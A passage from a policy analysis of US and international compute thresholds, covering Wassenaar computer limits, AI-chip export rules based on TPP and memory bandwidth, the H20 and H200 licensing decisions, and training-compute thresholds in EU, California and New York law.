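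The duty to report increases to Congress was still in force in 2023, when Commerce complied with it for the 70 WT level. Reporting had become more routine by then; in 2017, the Secretary of Commerce sent the report on the President's behalf. In its rule that year, the Bureau still described the law as applying to the "composite theoretical performance level", although the government had stopped using that measure for computers in 2006.

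Wassenaar changes its lists by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any change. This became a greater concern after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two months after the members had agreed on 70 WT. Russia, which the United States places in Tier 3, has little obvious reason to block a higher computer threshold, since that loosens a control, but it has much more reason to block new controls. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some chip-making equipment in parallel with partner countries, without a Wassenaar decision.

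The members probably reached consensus after the invasion on raising the levels for software and technology used to develop computers. These levels are lower than the one for computers themselves and have moved separately. They rose from 1.0 to 6.0 WT in the American rule of 2016, to 8.0 a year later, and to 15 on the European list of 2020. Hong Kong raised its figure to 24 WT in 2025. In 2023 it had adopted the 70 WT computer level from the December 2021 meeting without changing the software level, so the 24 WT figure probably comes from a later meeting.

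The limit for computers was still 70 WT on Hong Kong's list as revised on 8 July 2025, which is the latest confirmed level. The longest earlier gaps between increases were four years, and another gap of that length would have put the next increase in December 2025. Increases usually entered American law nine months after they were agreed, so one agreed then would have done so in about September 2026.

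The APP formula still ignores arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. AI chips mostly compute with such numbers, so the United States needed a different measure when it decided to restrict these chips in 2022.

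## 2022 to 2026: performance thresholds for AI chips

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Developers usually store each number in 16 bits, and increasingly in 8 or 4, while nuclear weapons simulations and most other traditional supercomputing need 64. APP counts only 64-bit arithmetic, so it excludes most of what an AI chip can do.

Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, lists a peak of 67 teraflops of 64-bit arithmetic for its H200. With the weight of 0.3 for ordinary processors, the chip's APP is about 20 WT, below the limit of 70. Nvidia's chips process numbers in groups of 32, which is probably too few to meet the definition of a vector processor, but even with the vector weight of 0.9, the H200's APP would be about 60 WT.

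At 16 bits, the H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure that the United States now uses for AI chips, multiplies that speed by the number of bits, which gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 (989.5 × 16). The TPP limit is 4,800. The H200 is therefore below a third of the APP limit but above three times the TPP limit.

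A server with eight H200s would be rated at about 161 WT if the exporter had to add the chips together, which depends on whether they share memory. APP might therefore catch some AI servers, but only because of their 64-bit arithmetic, which AI work hardly uses and a designer can leave out. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has only about 1 teraflop of 64-bit performance, or 0.3 WT. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* (2024) reported that the 70 WT limit did not affect the H20 or the RTX 4090D, a gaming chip. It corrected some technology sites that, in April 2024, had taken a government document's mention of the limit to be a new restriction on Nvidia's Chinese products.

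### The limits of October 2022

The United States set its AI-chip limits alone, without a Wassenaar decision, and revised them in both directions:

| Announced | Decision | In force | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licence needed at 4,800 TPP if the chip also has fast links to other chips | 21 October 2022 | Tighter |
| 17 October 2023 | Link speed dropped, performance density added | 17 November 2023 | Tighter |
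| 13 January 2025 | "Diffusion rule" with licences worldwide and national quotas | Withdrawn 13 May 2025, before most of it applied | Little change |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | At once | Tighter |
| July and August 2025 | H20 licences in return for a share of revenue | August 2025 | Looser |
| 8 December 2025 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips | 15 January 2026 | Looser |
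| November 2026 | Licence needed for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | 19 November 2026 | Tighter |

The first restriction came in late August 2022, when the US government sent letters telling Nvidia and its rival AMD that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China. Companies that built computers from these chips received no letters, so for several weeks they could still ship machines to China containing chips that Nvidia could not sell there without a licence. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) confirms that the computer builders' last day to ship to China without a licence was 21 October.

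Kendler, who ran export administration at the Bureau of Industry and Security, described two conditions in the new rule. A chip needed a licence if it could perform 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The first condition is the TPP limit, since 300 × 16 = 4,800. The full formula, which the Bureau set out under the name TPP in 2023, is:

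TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step contains two operations. The manufacturer adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip, repeats the calculation for each bit length and keeps the highest result. The H200 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so it scores 15,832 at both bit lengths.

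TPP again counts operations on short operands, as CTP did until 2006, but gives them less weight. A 16-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 64-bit one under TPP, compared with half as much under CTP.

Nvidia's A100, its leading chip until that year, performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it narrowly met both conditions. Officials had again chosen thresholds to fit a product, as they did in 1999 and 2000. This time they meant to restrict the product, whereas in the MTOPS years they usually set the limit just above a product to exempt it from controls.

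The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the rule by citing China's use of advanced computing for nuclear weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Kendler also said that the United States had previously tried to stay ahead of its competitors by a certain margin, but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. An unchanged limit serves that aim because the gap between what Americans and Chinese can buy widens with every new chip. The Bureau adopted a presumption of denial for exports of these chips to China, under which officials refuse a licence unless the applicant can show why they should grant it.

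The rule took effect for chips two weeks after its announcement, and the public could comment only after that. The 60-day wait that still delays increases in the computer threshold did not apply because Commerce was tightening a control.

A separate part of the rule covered clusters, which APP largely leaves out. It required a licence for many otherwise uncontrolled chips if the seller knew the buyer would put them in a Chinese supercomputer, defined as an installation whose machines have a combined 64-bit performance of at least 100 petaflops within a certain physical volume.

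### Chips made to fit the limits

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by selling chips that failed one. About a month after the rule came out, it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same arithmetic speed but links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it did the same with the newer H100, calling the modified chip the H800.

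IFP, a Washington research institute that favours tighter limits, reports that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s. Officials took a year and ten days to revise the rule. In July 2023, during that work, the American semiconductor industry's trade association asked them to delay further restrictions until they had consulted companies more widely.

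The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the condition on links, so 4,800 TPP alone was enough to require a licence. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts of the chip made with advanced transistors.

The performance density threshold stops a company from avoiding the 4,800 TPP threshold by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. If Nvidia split it into eight chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,979, but its density would still be 19.4. Each would therefore need a licence under the 2023 rule, which covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. If Nvidia split it into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583 and would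 not meet the 1,600 minimum, but a buyer would have to link ten times as many chips.

The Bureau created a new licence exception for data-centre chips that were below the main limits but had either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that selling these chips may require an expedited review or no licence, depending on the destination and buyer. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) judged the whole package, which also covered chip-making equipment, more ambitious than the original 2022 controls.

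The new rule also covered a consumer product, much as the 2,000 MTOPS level had covered the Power Mac. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, had a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D, which had a TPP of about 4,700.

Nvidia made the H20 for data centres. This chip has a TPP of 2,368, 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 threshold, and a performance density of 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100 but sold it with only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic performance.

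Nvidia did not have to cut the H20's memory, however, because neither TPP nor performance density takes memory into account. GAO had criticized MTOPS for the same omission in 2000. An AI model has to read its stored parameters from memory to produce each word of an answer, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for this work, which is called inference. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes per second from memory, and the H100 about 3.35. IFP found the H20 20 per cent faster at inference than the banned H100, which almost exactly matches the ratio of their memory speeds.

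This gap was smaller in 2023, when developers used inference mainly to serve customers. By 2025 they also used it to generate training data and to let models reason at length before answering, so a chip that was good at inference also helped develop new models.

### The diffusion rule and the H20 decisions

In its last week in office, the Biden administration announced a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. It largely exempted eighteen close allies and kept the bar on China and other arms-embargoed countries. Most other countries could each have imported chips with a combined TPP of about 790 million through 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s, with more available to approved data-centre operators. This cap was a new kind of threshold because it limited the total computing power a country could buy, not just the speed of each chip. The administration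 wanted to stop smuggling through third countries and keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

Nvidia publicly called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American leadership. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, which left the 2023 limits in place.

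In April 2025 IFP urged the government to stop an order by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. It argued that the sale would break the supercomputer rule. To stay below the rule's limit, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 each, which would make little sense for companies that benefit from putting their chips together.

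Shortly afterwards Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because the chips might be used in supercomputers there. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials again acted by letter and did not change the TPP and density limits. The letter came about eighteen months after the rule the H20 was designed to comply with.

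The restriction lasted three months, from April to July, and no technical finding about the chips changed in that time. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May that the export controls had failed and helped Chinese competitors. He lobbied President Trump directly, and in July Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences. In August the administration agreed to license the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from sales in China.

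### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25 per cent payment to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect 38 days later. Officials now consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The April 2025 letter to Nvidia had already used memory bandwidth, but the 2026 revision was the first published rule to limit it for AI chips. IFP had proposed such a limit nine months earlier.

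According to Introl, the H200 is well within both limits, while AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, one per cent below the first limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000. The Bureau named both chips as examples and evidently set the limits to fit the MI325X.

The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company can't design a new one to fit. The exporter also has to certify several things about the sale:

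- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers
- the exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them
- the Chinese customer will screen its own users and keep out unauthorised remote ones
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) notes that the testing requirement also brings chips made in Taiwan through the United States, where the government can collect its 25 per cent as a tariff. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, reports that critics have questioned whether that tariff is legal.

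Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the rule could let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. A million H200s have a combined TPP of 15.8 billion, about five times the 3.1 billion of the H20 order that the government had stopped nine months earlier.

The Bureau justified the change by citing "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, but did not publish an estimate of what Chinese companies or the Chinese armed forces could do with this much computing power. GAO had criticised the same omission in the reports on MTOPS that the President had to send to Congress. No such report was required for the H200 rule, which the Bureau issued as final, without a comment period.

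Nvidia wanted to sell in China so that customers there would keep depending on its products. Tang and Tran doubt that the policy achieves this. They cite reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, and told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary.

### Remote access and the 2026 defence bill

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing time from a data centre in another country. In February 2026, Tang and Tran described this as the easiest way around the controls. By then the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring cloud services under export control law.

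The Commerce Department acted before that bill became law. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies the control to the chip and the data centre that houses it, an approach that experts consulted by Tang and Tran had considered quite feasible for data centres abroad.

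Those experts also warned that customers could get around a limit on rented computing by splitting one job between about ten clusters. Officials might therefore have to set the limit ten times lower than the amount that concerned them. A lower limit would subject more universities and small companies to checks, and cloud providers might have to compare the behaviour of accounts to find those working together.

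Congress meanwhile moved to restrict the chips themselves. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The act would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three other measures to the next defence bill, and Beijing condemned them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften them (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026).

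This time the companies had less success. In early December, Senator Tim Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, gave the measures the last approval they needed, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The same week, senators questioned Huang about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The Business Times reported that, as of 9 December, all three measures were in the House's final version of the defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would block sales to China of chips comparable to Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

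The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Senator Jim Banks introduced it in the U.S. Senate in April, would put the limits into law. It would set the limit at 21,000 TPP for chips already on the market but only 4,800 for chips first sold after 1 January 2026, which would stop companies from designing new products just below the higher figure. It would also cover any data-centre chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, such as the H20, which has almost three times that bandwidth.

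Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress the application and a security assessment at least 30 days before approving any licence. The 1997 law had required a report only when the President raised the computer threshold. Officials could not change the bill's technical limits until two years after giving Congress a national AI strategy, and then only if a majority of an interagency committee agreed.

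### A limit that did not rise with the market

The main TPP limit for China was 4,800 in October 2022 and had not changed four years later. Since 2023, it has applied regardless of the speed of a chip's links. Nvidia's best chip had a TPP of about 5,000 when officials were drafting the first rule, and its Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. Over a similar period in the MTOPS years, officials raised the limit several times.

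The H200 terms were a partial return to the old practice. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, defending them by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". If the October 2022 threshold of 4,800 had doubled every 18 months, it would have reached about 21,500 by January 2026, close to the 21,000 that the Bureau chose. This is probably a coincidence, since the Bureau's figure closely fits AMD's chip, but the highest speed open to Chinese buyers rose at the pace that people once considered normal for computers. Each sale still required a licence, unlike sales under the MTOPS exceptions.

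If a limit stays unchanged, ordinary products eventually reach it. CSET's *A Growing Yard* found that the AI-chip limits were beginning to cover central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in any computer. CPU makers seldom publish the speeds needed to calculate TPP, so CSET asked the Bureau for guidance on calculating it. The AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced excludes CPUs, which would avoid repeating the early-1990s dispute over workstations.

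Delay in tightening a control can also give buyers time to stockpile, whereas a slow increase in the MTOPS limit cost American exporters some sales. According to IFP, news of planned controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, leaked nearly six months before they took effect in December 2024, and the Chinese company Huawei stockpiled a year's supply.

### What the MTOPS years imply for AI chips

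In *H200*, James Lewis, a technology policy analyst who worked for many years at CSIS, argues that the United States is repeating an old mistake. He says the MTOPS limits failed because buyers could combine slower chips that needed no licence, and because chips improved so fast that officials constantly had to change the limits. He adds that the controls encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, which now ranks third in the world by production. He sees the same pattern in American controls on satellites, encryption and drones, where foreign companies took over markets that American ones had been forbidden to serve. He recommends capturing the Chinese market instead.

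The record of the MTOPS years supports his first two points well, but his third is harder to establish. From 1999 the United States raised its limits so quickly that it refused China very few computers. Those controls can therefore explain only a small part of China's investment in chips. India is the better example from that period, because it built its own supercomputer while Washington was reviewing Cray's application.

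Supporters of the chip limits reply that the market has changed. In 2000 anyone could build a cluster from PC parts sold by companies all over the world. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* gives this as a reason the chips became the focus of controls. IFP reported in 2025 that Huawei's newest chip would reach about 60 per cent of the H100's performance at inference, and that Huawei had the parts for only about a million of them. Many of the central components came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, through shell companies and in breach of American rules. The legal test of foreign availability requires supply in sufficient quantity, and IFP concluded that China had no substitute by that test.

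Buyers can still reach high total performance by combining slower chips such as the H20. The 1.3 million H20s in the 2025 order had the same total TPP as about 194,000 H100s, although each chip was below the limits. This approach requires far more chips and links and loses some performance, but the same was true of PC clusters. Unlike PC parts in 2000, however, all the H20s came from one American company, so the government could stop the order with a letter. A low threshold can therefore work against clusters as long as the supply of chips just below it is also concentrated and officials are willing to act when a company designs a chip to fit under it.

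DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is evidence that the controls slowed his company down, but Lewis's argument is about what happens later, when Chinese manufacturers have had years to develop substitutes.

The H200 terms offer an early test of Lewis's remedy. If American restrictions were the main reason for China's push to make its own chips, relaxing them should have weakened that push. Tang and Tran saw no sign of this by February 2026, although a month is a very short time to judge. The United States had also reversed its rules for the H20 twice in 2025, which gave Beijing good reason not to rely on American supply. The controls may well have strengthened China's resolve in 2022, as Lewis believes, but loosening them now would not necessarily undo that effect.

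### Proposals for a limit that moves by rule

People on both sides complain that the government changes its limits too slowly or too unpredictably. IFP asked for controls that officials could update regularly, with memory bandwidth as one of the measures. It also proposed a technical team, preferably in the government's AI Safety Institute, to forecast which chips would matter. It said people in the industry had recognised that inference chips were important almost a year before its April 2025 paper.

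The U.S. House of Representatives' *SCALE Act* (2026), a discussion draft by Representative John Moolenaar from April 2026, proposes an indexed threshold based on what China can make for itself. Every year the Secretary of Commerce would identify the best AI chip that Chinese companies both design and manufacture in China, and would set the limit at no more than 110 per cent of its performance. The Chinese chip would count only if its makers produced enough to meet at least a quarter of demand in the countries of concern. If no chip passed that test, officials would refuse all licences.

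An H200, for example, could be sold to China only after a Chinese chip with a TPP of about 14,400 had reached that volume, and the H200 would have to pass similar tests for memory and links. Officials would also normally refuse a licence that would bring the total AI hardware available to countries of concern above 5 per cent of the amount in the United States.

The index that the Sandia laboratory proposed in 2000 would have risen with the American market. Moolenaar's index follows foreign availability, and would let the American lead grow as long as Chinese production stagnated. It is more clearly connected to security than Sandia's index, because denying a buyer what it can already get in quantity at home achieves little.

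But the draft's limit depends on reliable figures for Chinese output and demand, which American officials would have to estimate with help from the intelligence agencies. The draft also has conflicting aims. It seeks to use American exports to crowd Chinese manufacturers out of their own market, yet the limit would rise only after those manufacturers had won a quarter of that market. A higher limit would not guarantee any exports either, because the draft does not require the Secretary to approve a licence for a chip below the limit.

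## 2023 to 2026: updating thresholds for AI training compute

The chip rules limit how fast a chip can calculate. Since 2023 governments have also set thresholds for the total operations a developer uses to train an AI model. That total depends on time as well as speed. Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers, 10,000 H200s would take about 117 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the most common threshold, and 100,000 would take less than 12 days.

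A developer that crosses one of these thresholds can still train and sell its model, but takes on duties such as reporting to the government, publishing safety documents or assessing the model's risks. The thresholds therefore affect trade less than the MTOPS limits did. An outdated threshold either leaves a dangerous model unscrutinized or burdens developers of unremarkable models.

### The numbers and who can change them

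| Law | Threshold (operations) | Who can change it | When | Changed by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Secretary of Commerce | Regularly, as needed | No, and the President revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | European Commission | When necessary | Apparently not |
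| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | 10²⁶ | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (amended March 2026) | 10²⁶ | Probably only the legislature, after yearly reports | First report due from 1 January 2028 | Number kept, two other tests removed |

President Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers of the largest general-purpose models to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The Secretary of Commerce was to define which models the duty covered, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update that definition regularly. Until the Secretary issued a definition, the default threshold of 10²⁶ operations applied.

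The order did not list any evidence that the Secretary had to consider, and it did not require a waiting period or a report to Congress. Commerce could therefore have changed this threshold far more easily than the MTOPS limits, but it never did. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

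The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* includes models with high-impact capabilities in this class, and the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission must amend the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but does not specify whether either should raise or lower the number.

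The Commission makes such changes by delegated act, which is legislation that it adopts itself under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council. Article 97 grants the power for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews it automatically unless one of those two bodies objects. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before the five years end, so by about the end of October 2028. The Commission's online copy of Article 51 still gives the threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

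An outdated threshold is less serious in Europe, where it is only a presumption and the Commission can correct a mistake about one model without changing the rule for all of them. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer of a model above 10²⁵ can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

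California has a stricter rule for which computation counts toward its threshold. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, developers must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good answers or successful actions. All developers of "frontier models", the law's term for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, must publish basic information about them and report serious incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing a risk framework, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

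The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. Earlier proposals would have delegated more of this power. A 2024 committee amendment to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed, would have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to another Assembly analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the final version as giving the department the power to recommend updates.

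New York started with a more complicated test. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original RAISE Act covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The act also covered any model a developer made from one of these by distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one. The amendments, which take effect on 1 January 2027, removed the cost and distillation tests but kept the 10²⁶-operation threshold.

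The New York State Senate's text requires an office in the state's financial regulator to publish a yearly report with any "recommended updates to this article". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the regulator's rulemaking authority broad. But the statute itself sets the threshold, and a regulation ordinarily cannot override a statute, so changing the threshold would probably require a new act.

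Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Congress has not. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards with duties that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models", but the Congressional Research Service describes the resulting oversight as voluntary. California's Department of Technology has to follow any federal definition as far as it suits the purposes of SB 53.

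### Why progress can push the number up or down

In the MTOPS years, progress only ever pushed the limit up. With training compute, the right direction depends on what the threshold is for.

If lawmakers want a training-compute threshold to cover every model with a certain capability, they have to keep lowering it, because algorithmic efficiency (the capability obtained from a given amount of compute) keeps rising. If they want to cover only the most advanced models of the day, they have to keep raising it, because developers' largest training runs keep growing.

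*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a lower estimate, from a 2024 study, of two to six times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports the sixfold estimate but uses threefold in its own calculation.

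| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |

Newsom signed SB 53 fifteen months before the first recommendations are due. At the sixfold rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when he signed will need about 10²⁵, the European threshold, by then.

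The largest training runs have meanwhile grown by about four times a year, according to *From AGI to ASI*, or five according to the *International AI Safety Report*. No single threshold can track both the largest runs and capability for long. If the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's October 2023 order had risen fourfold a year, it would have reached about 7 × 10²⁷ by December 2026, 37 months later. If it had fallen sixfold a year to follow capability, it would now be about 4 × 10²³, some 18,000 times lower.

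The computer controls faced a milder version of this problem, because better algorithms also reduced the computing power needed for a given military task. Export officials could not lower their limits to match, because a limit below the speed of ordinary computers would have stopped ordinary trade. Lawmakers have more room to lower a training threshold, because crossing it only triggers legal obligations. In California, the revenue test would also spare small companies the heaviest obligations, though they would still have to publish information and report incidents.

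Delay also matters more for training-compute thresholds than for computer-speed thresholds. The median lag for a Wassenaar increase is nine months. In that time, computer speeds that double every 18 months grow by 41 per cent, while the compute needed for a given capability falls by almost three-quarters if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

The existing laws do not make clear which of the two purposes the threshold serves. California's Department of Technology must recommend a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which supports raising the threshold as training runs grow. But the Legislature stated in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may then need to pass further laws.

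After DeepSeek showed that developers could train strong models with less compute, the law firm Pinsent Masons set out reasons for the EU to raise or lower its threshold. Raising it would fit the Commission's effort to reduce regulation, since a Commission spokesman had suggested that the existing number would cover many models. Lowering it would recognise that other developers were likely to follow DeepSeek's example. The firm added that the Commission could designate individual models regardless of the threshold, which may explain why it has felt little pressure to choose.

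### Anthropic's models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as writing that many of the models had used "considerably less". It adds that Anthropic later clarified that the figures included reinforcement learning.

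If California counts the operations the same way, most of these models are not frontier models under SB 53, and Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when it releases one. But the counts may differ, because the law includes the compute that went into any earlier model a developer builds on, and it is unclear from Anthropic's published statement whether its figures include that compute.

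Anthropic probably remains covered. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above 10²⁶ operations. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same discussion that Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. The EU's lower threshold would still cover any model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

The disclosure fits the estimates of rising efficiency but does not test them, since Anthropic gave no figure for any individual model. An earlier example is OpenAI's GPT-5. It did better than GPT-4.5 on several tests, including one of doctoral-level science questions, though the *International AI Safety Report* judges that it probably took less compute to train. A threshold set just below GPT-4.5's training compute could have missed GPT-5, the stronger model.

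backslashN called the news bad for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a secret project might now succeed with an unmonitored one. Nesov disputed this. It depends, he replied, on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the newest methods cut that to a third, another developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it. Those figures are his guesses, and his argument has a time limit. At the sixfold rate, the 10²⁶ would fall to 1.7 × 10²⁵ within a year.

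### Figures from the companies under regulation

In 2001 the case for a limit of 190,000 MTOPS depended on manufacturers' forecasts, which Commerce did not check. Lewis has applied the lessons of MTOPS to chips, but relying on companies' unchecked figures is a more serious problem for training compute, because a regulator cannot look up how much compute a model was trained with in a product catalogue, or buy the model and measure it.

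Outsiders can only estimate how much compute was used to train a model. Nesov first estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about the work of 50,000 H100s. After Kaplan's disclosure, he guessed that 25,000 H100s might be closer. An official who relied on his first estimate could have placed these models on the wrong side of a 10²⁶ threshold.

SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that someone other than the developer can verify. The 10²⁶-operation threshold does not seem to meet this test today. The law forbids companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, but has no similar clause specifically about compute totals.

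The companies' interests also differ from those of the computer makers. A manufacturer in 2001 gained from an exaggerated forecast because it helped to raise the limit. An AI developer gains from a low compute figure for its own model because the duties may then not apply. Anthropic's disclosure may put particular models outside the California law, but it also gives legislators a good reason to lower the threshold.

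Outside assessors could improve on what officials had in 2001. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its compute and announces plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has already had some access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

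Anthropic said the removed information could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible concern. Unlike GAO in 2002, METR had seen the evidence. But a legislator deciding on a threshold still has little means of checking the conclusion, much like members of Congress in 2002.

### Duties to give reasons

Presidents submitted the reports that the 1997 law required, but GAO repeatedly found them incomplete, particularly about the effect on American security. Training compute has no comparable record yet. California's first recommendations are due within weeks, and New York's first report is more than a year away.

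California's law is more specific than the others about what the Department of Technology must consider:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it
- how simple the test is
- whether outsiders can verify the result.

These are sensible questions about whether the law is workable, but none concerns what a model just above or just below the threshold can do, or who could misuse it. The Department must also assess recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes. That assessment could cover capabilities and misuse but does not have to, so the Department could comply fully and still omit the subject that GAO found missing from the MTOPS reports.

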